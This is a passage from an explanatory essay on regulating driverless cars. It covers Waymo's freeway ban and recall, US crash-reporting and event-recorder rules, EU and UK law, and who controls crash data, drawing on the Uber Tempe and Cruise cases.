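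Waymo told ABC News that neither incident involved a collision or an injury (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, but kept its service running on ordinary streets. Paoletto reports that Waymo planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. On 20 November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update. According to Hogan, the recall covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

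The DMV said it acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incursions of 18 May. Its decision did not depend on whether the software had failed to recognise the closures or had given them too little weight, because either fault endangered the people working there. The DMV was right not to wait for an explanation, since the repeated incursions were enough to show that Waymo's repair had not worked.

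A pattern helps less in deciding when the cars can return. ABC News reports that Waymo must first provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. A clean record would take a long time to build, but engineers who knew the cause could first test the repair on recorded closures where that cause was present.

An explanation could also show how far the problem extends. The traffic break happened outside a construction zone, with no cones or closed lane, but like the construction-zone incidents and the junctions in the recall, it involved people temporarily overriding the normal rules of the road. Hogan regards this social side of driving as the hard part for robotaxis. If one software weakness caused all these problems, a repair for cones alone will not be enough. They may also be separate faults that only look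 alike, and the number of incidents cannot show which is true.

### What companies must record and report

A regulator can see a pattern only if somebody reports the events. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, under its Standing General Order. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious crashes. The order does not require a report when a car drives into a closed lane but hits nothing, because that is not a crash.

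This gap affected NHTSA's 2023 investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The agency had two crash reports under the order. It found two more incidents in public reports, both involving cars that had encroached on people in crosswalks. California has since created another source of information by letting police, from July 2026, issue a notice to the company behind a driverless car that breaks a traffic law.

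American rules for event data recorders specify what a recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one. The traditional minimum covers speed and braking in the five seconds before a crash. At Tempe, the first detection came 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a recorder with that limit would have missed it even if it had stored detections. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the period to 20 seconds for later vehicles, with ten readings a second instead of two. The longer record will give a much better picture of how a car moved, but it still will not include what the software detected.

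In the European Union, all new cars have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. Cars with automated driving must also record when the system was on and when it asked a human to take over. These records help establish whether a person or the system was driving, which is already clear for an empty robotaxi. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities after the vehicles enter service.

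Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses the kind of problem that arose with Cruise by making it a crime for a company to give false safety information about an authorised vehicle or to withhold relevant information. The penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, which should make engineers more willing to speak openly about a fault. The scheme is not yet fully in operation, so nobody knows how well criminal penalties and no-blame investigations will work together.

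### Who may see the data

The most revealing records are also the most intrusive. At Tempe, an inward-facing camera and the safety driver's phone records showed what the driver had been doing. The same kind of camera in a robotaxi films passengers, and the outer cameras film everybody on the street. A safety driver can reasonably expect some monitoring at work, but pedestrians have not agreed to be filmed. Companies can reduce the intrusion by quickly deleting most footage and keeping only the moments around a crash or near miss, but this works only if the software recognises the event. Cruise's car recorded its crash as a side collision when it had run over a woman, and a car that does not register hitting Molly might delete the only evidence.

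EU law protects drivers by requiring recorder data to be anonymous and by limiting the authorities' use of it to accident research and analysis. American federal law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, with exceptions that include court orders and federal safety investigations. This protects motorists from insurers downloading their data without permission. When the car is a robotaxi, the same rule gives control of the data to the company whose conduct is in question, so Molly's family would have to obtain the record through a court or wait for an official investigation.

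Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their data private, because a detailed log can reveal to competitors how a planner works. According to the ITU report, some companies will probably resist sharing data, but standardised data on how and why collisions happen, and on near collisions, would help compare the safety of self-driving and ordinary cars. But the rule that discarded Herzberg's movements was part of Uber's proprietary software, and the public could not have understood her death without knowing about it. The NTSB published the sequence of classifications and described the rule in plain words, so other developers could learn what to check in their own cars without seeing Uber's code.
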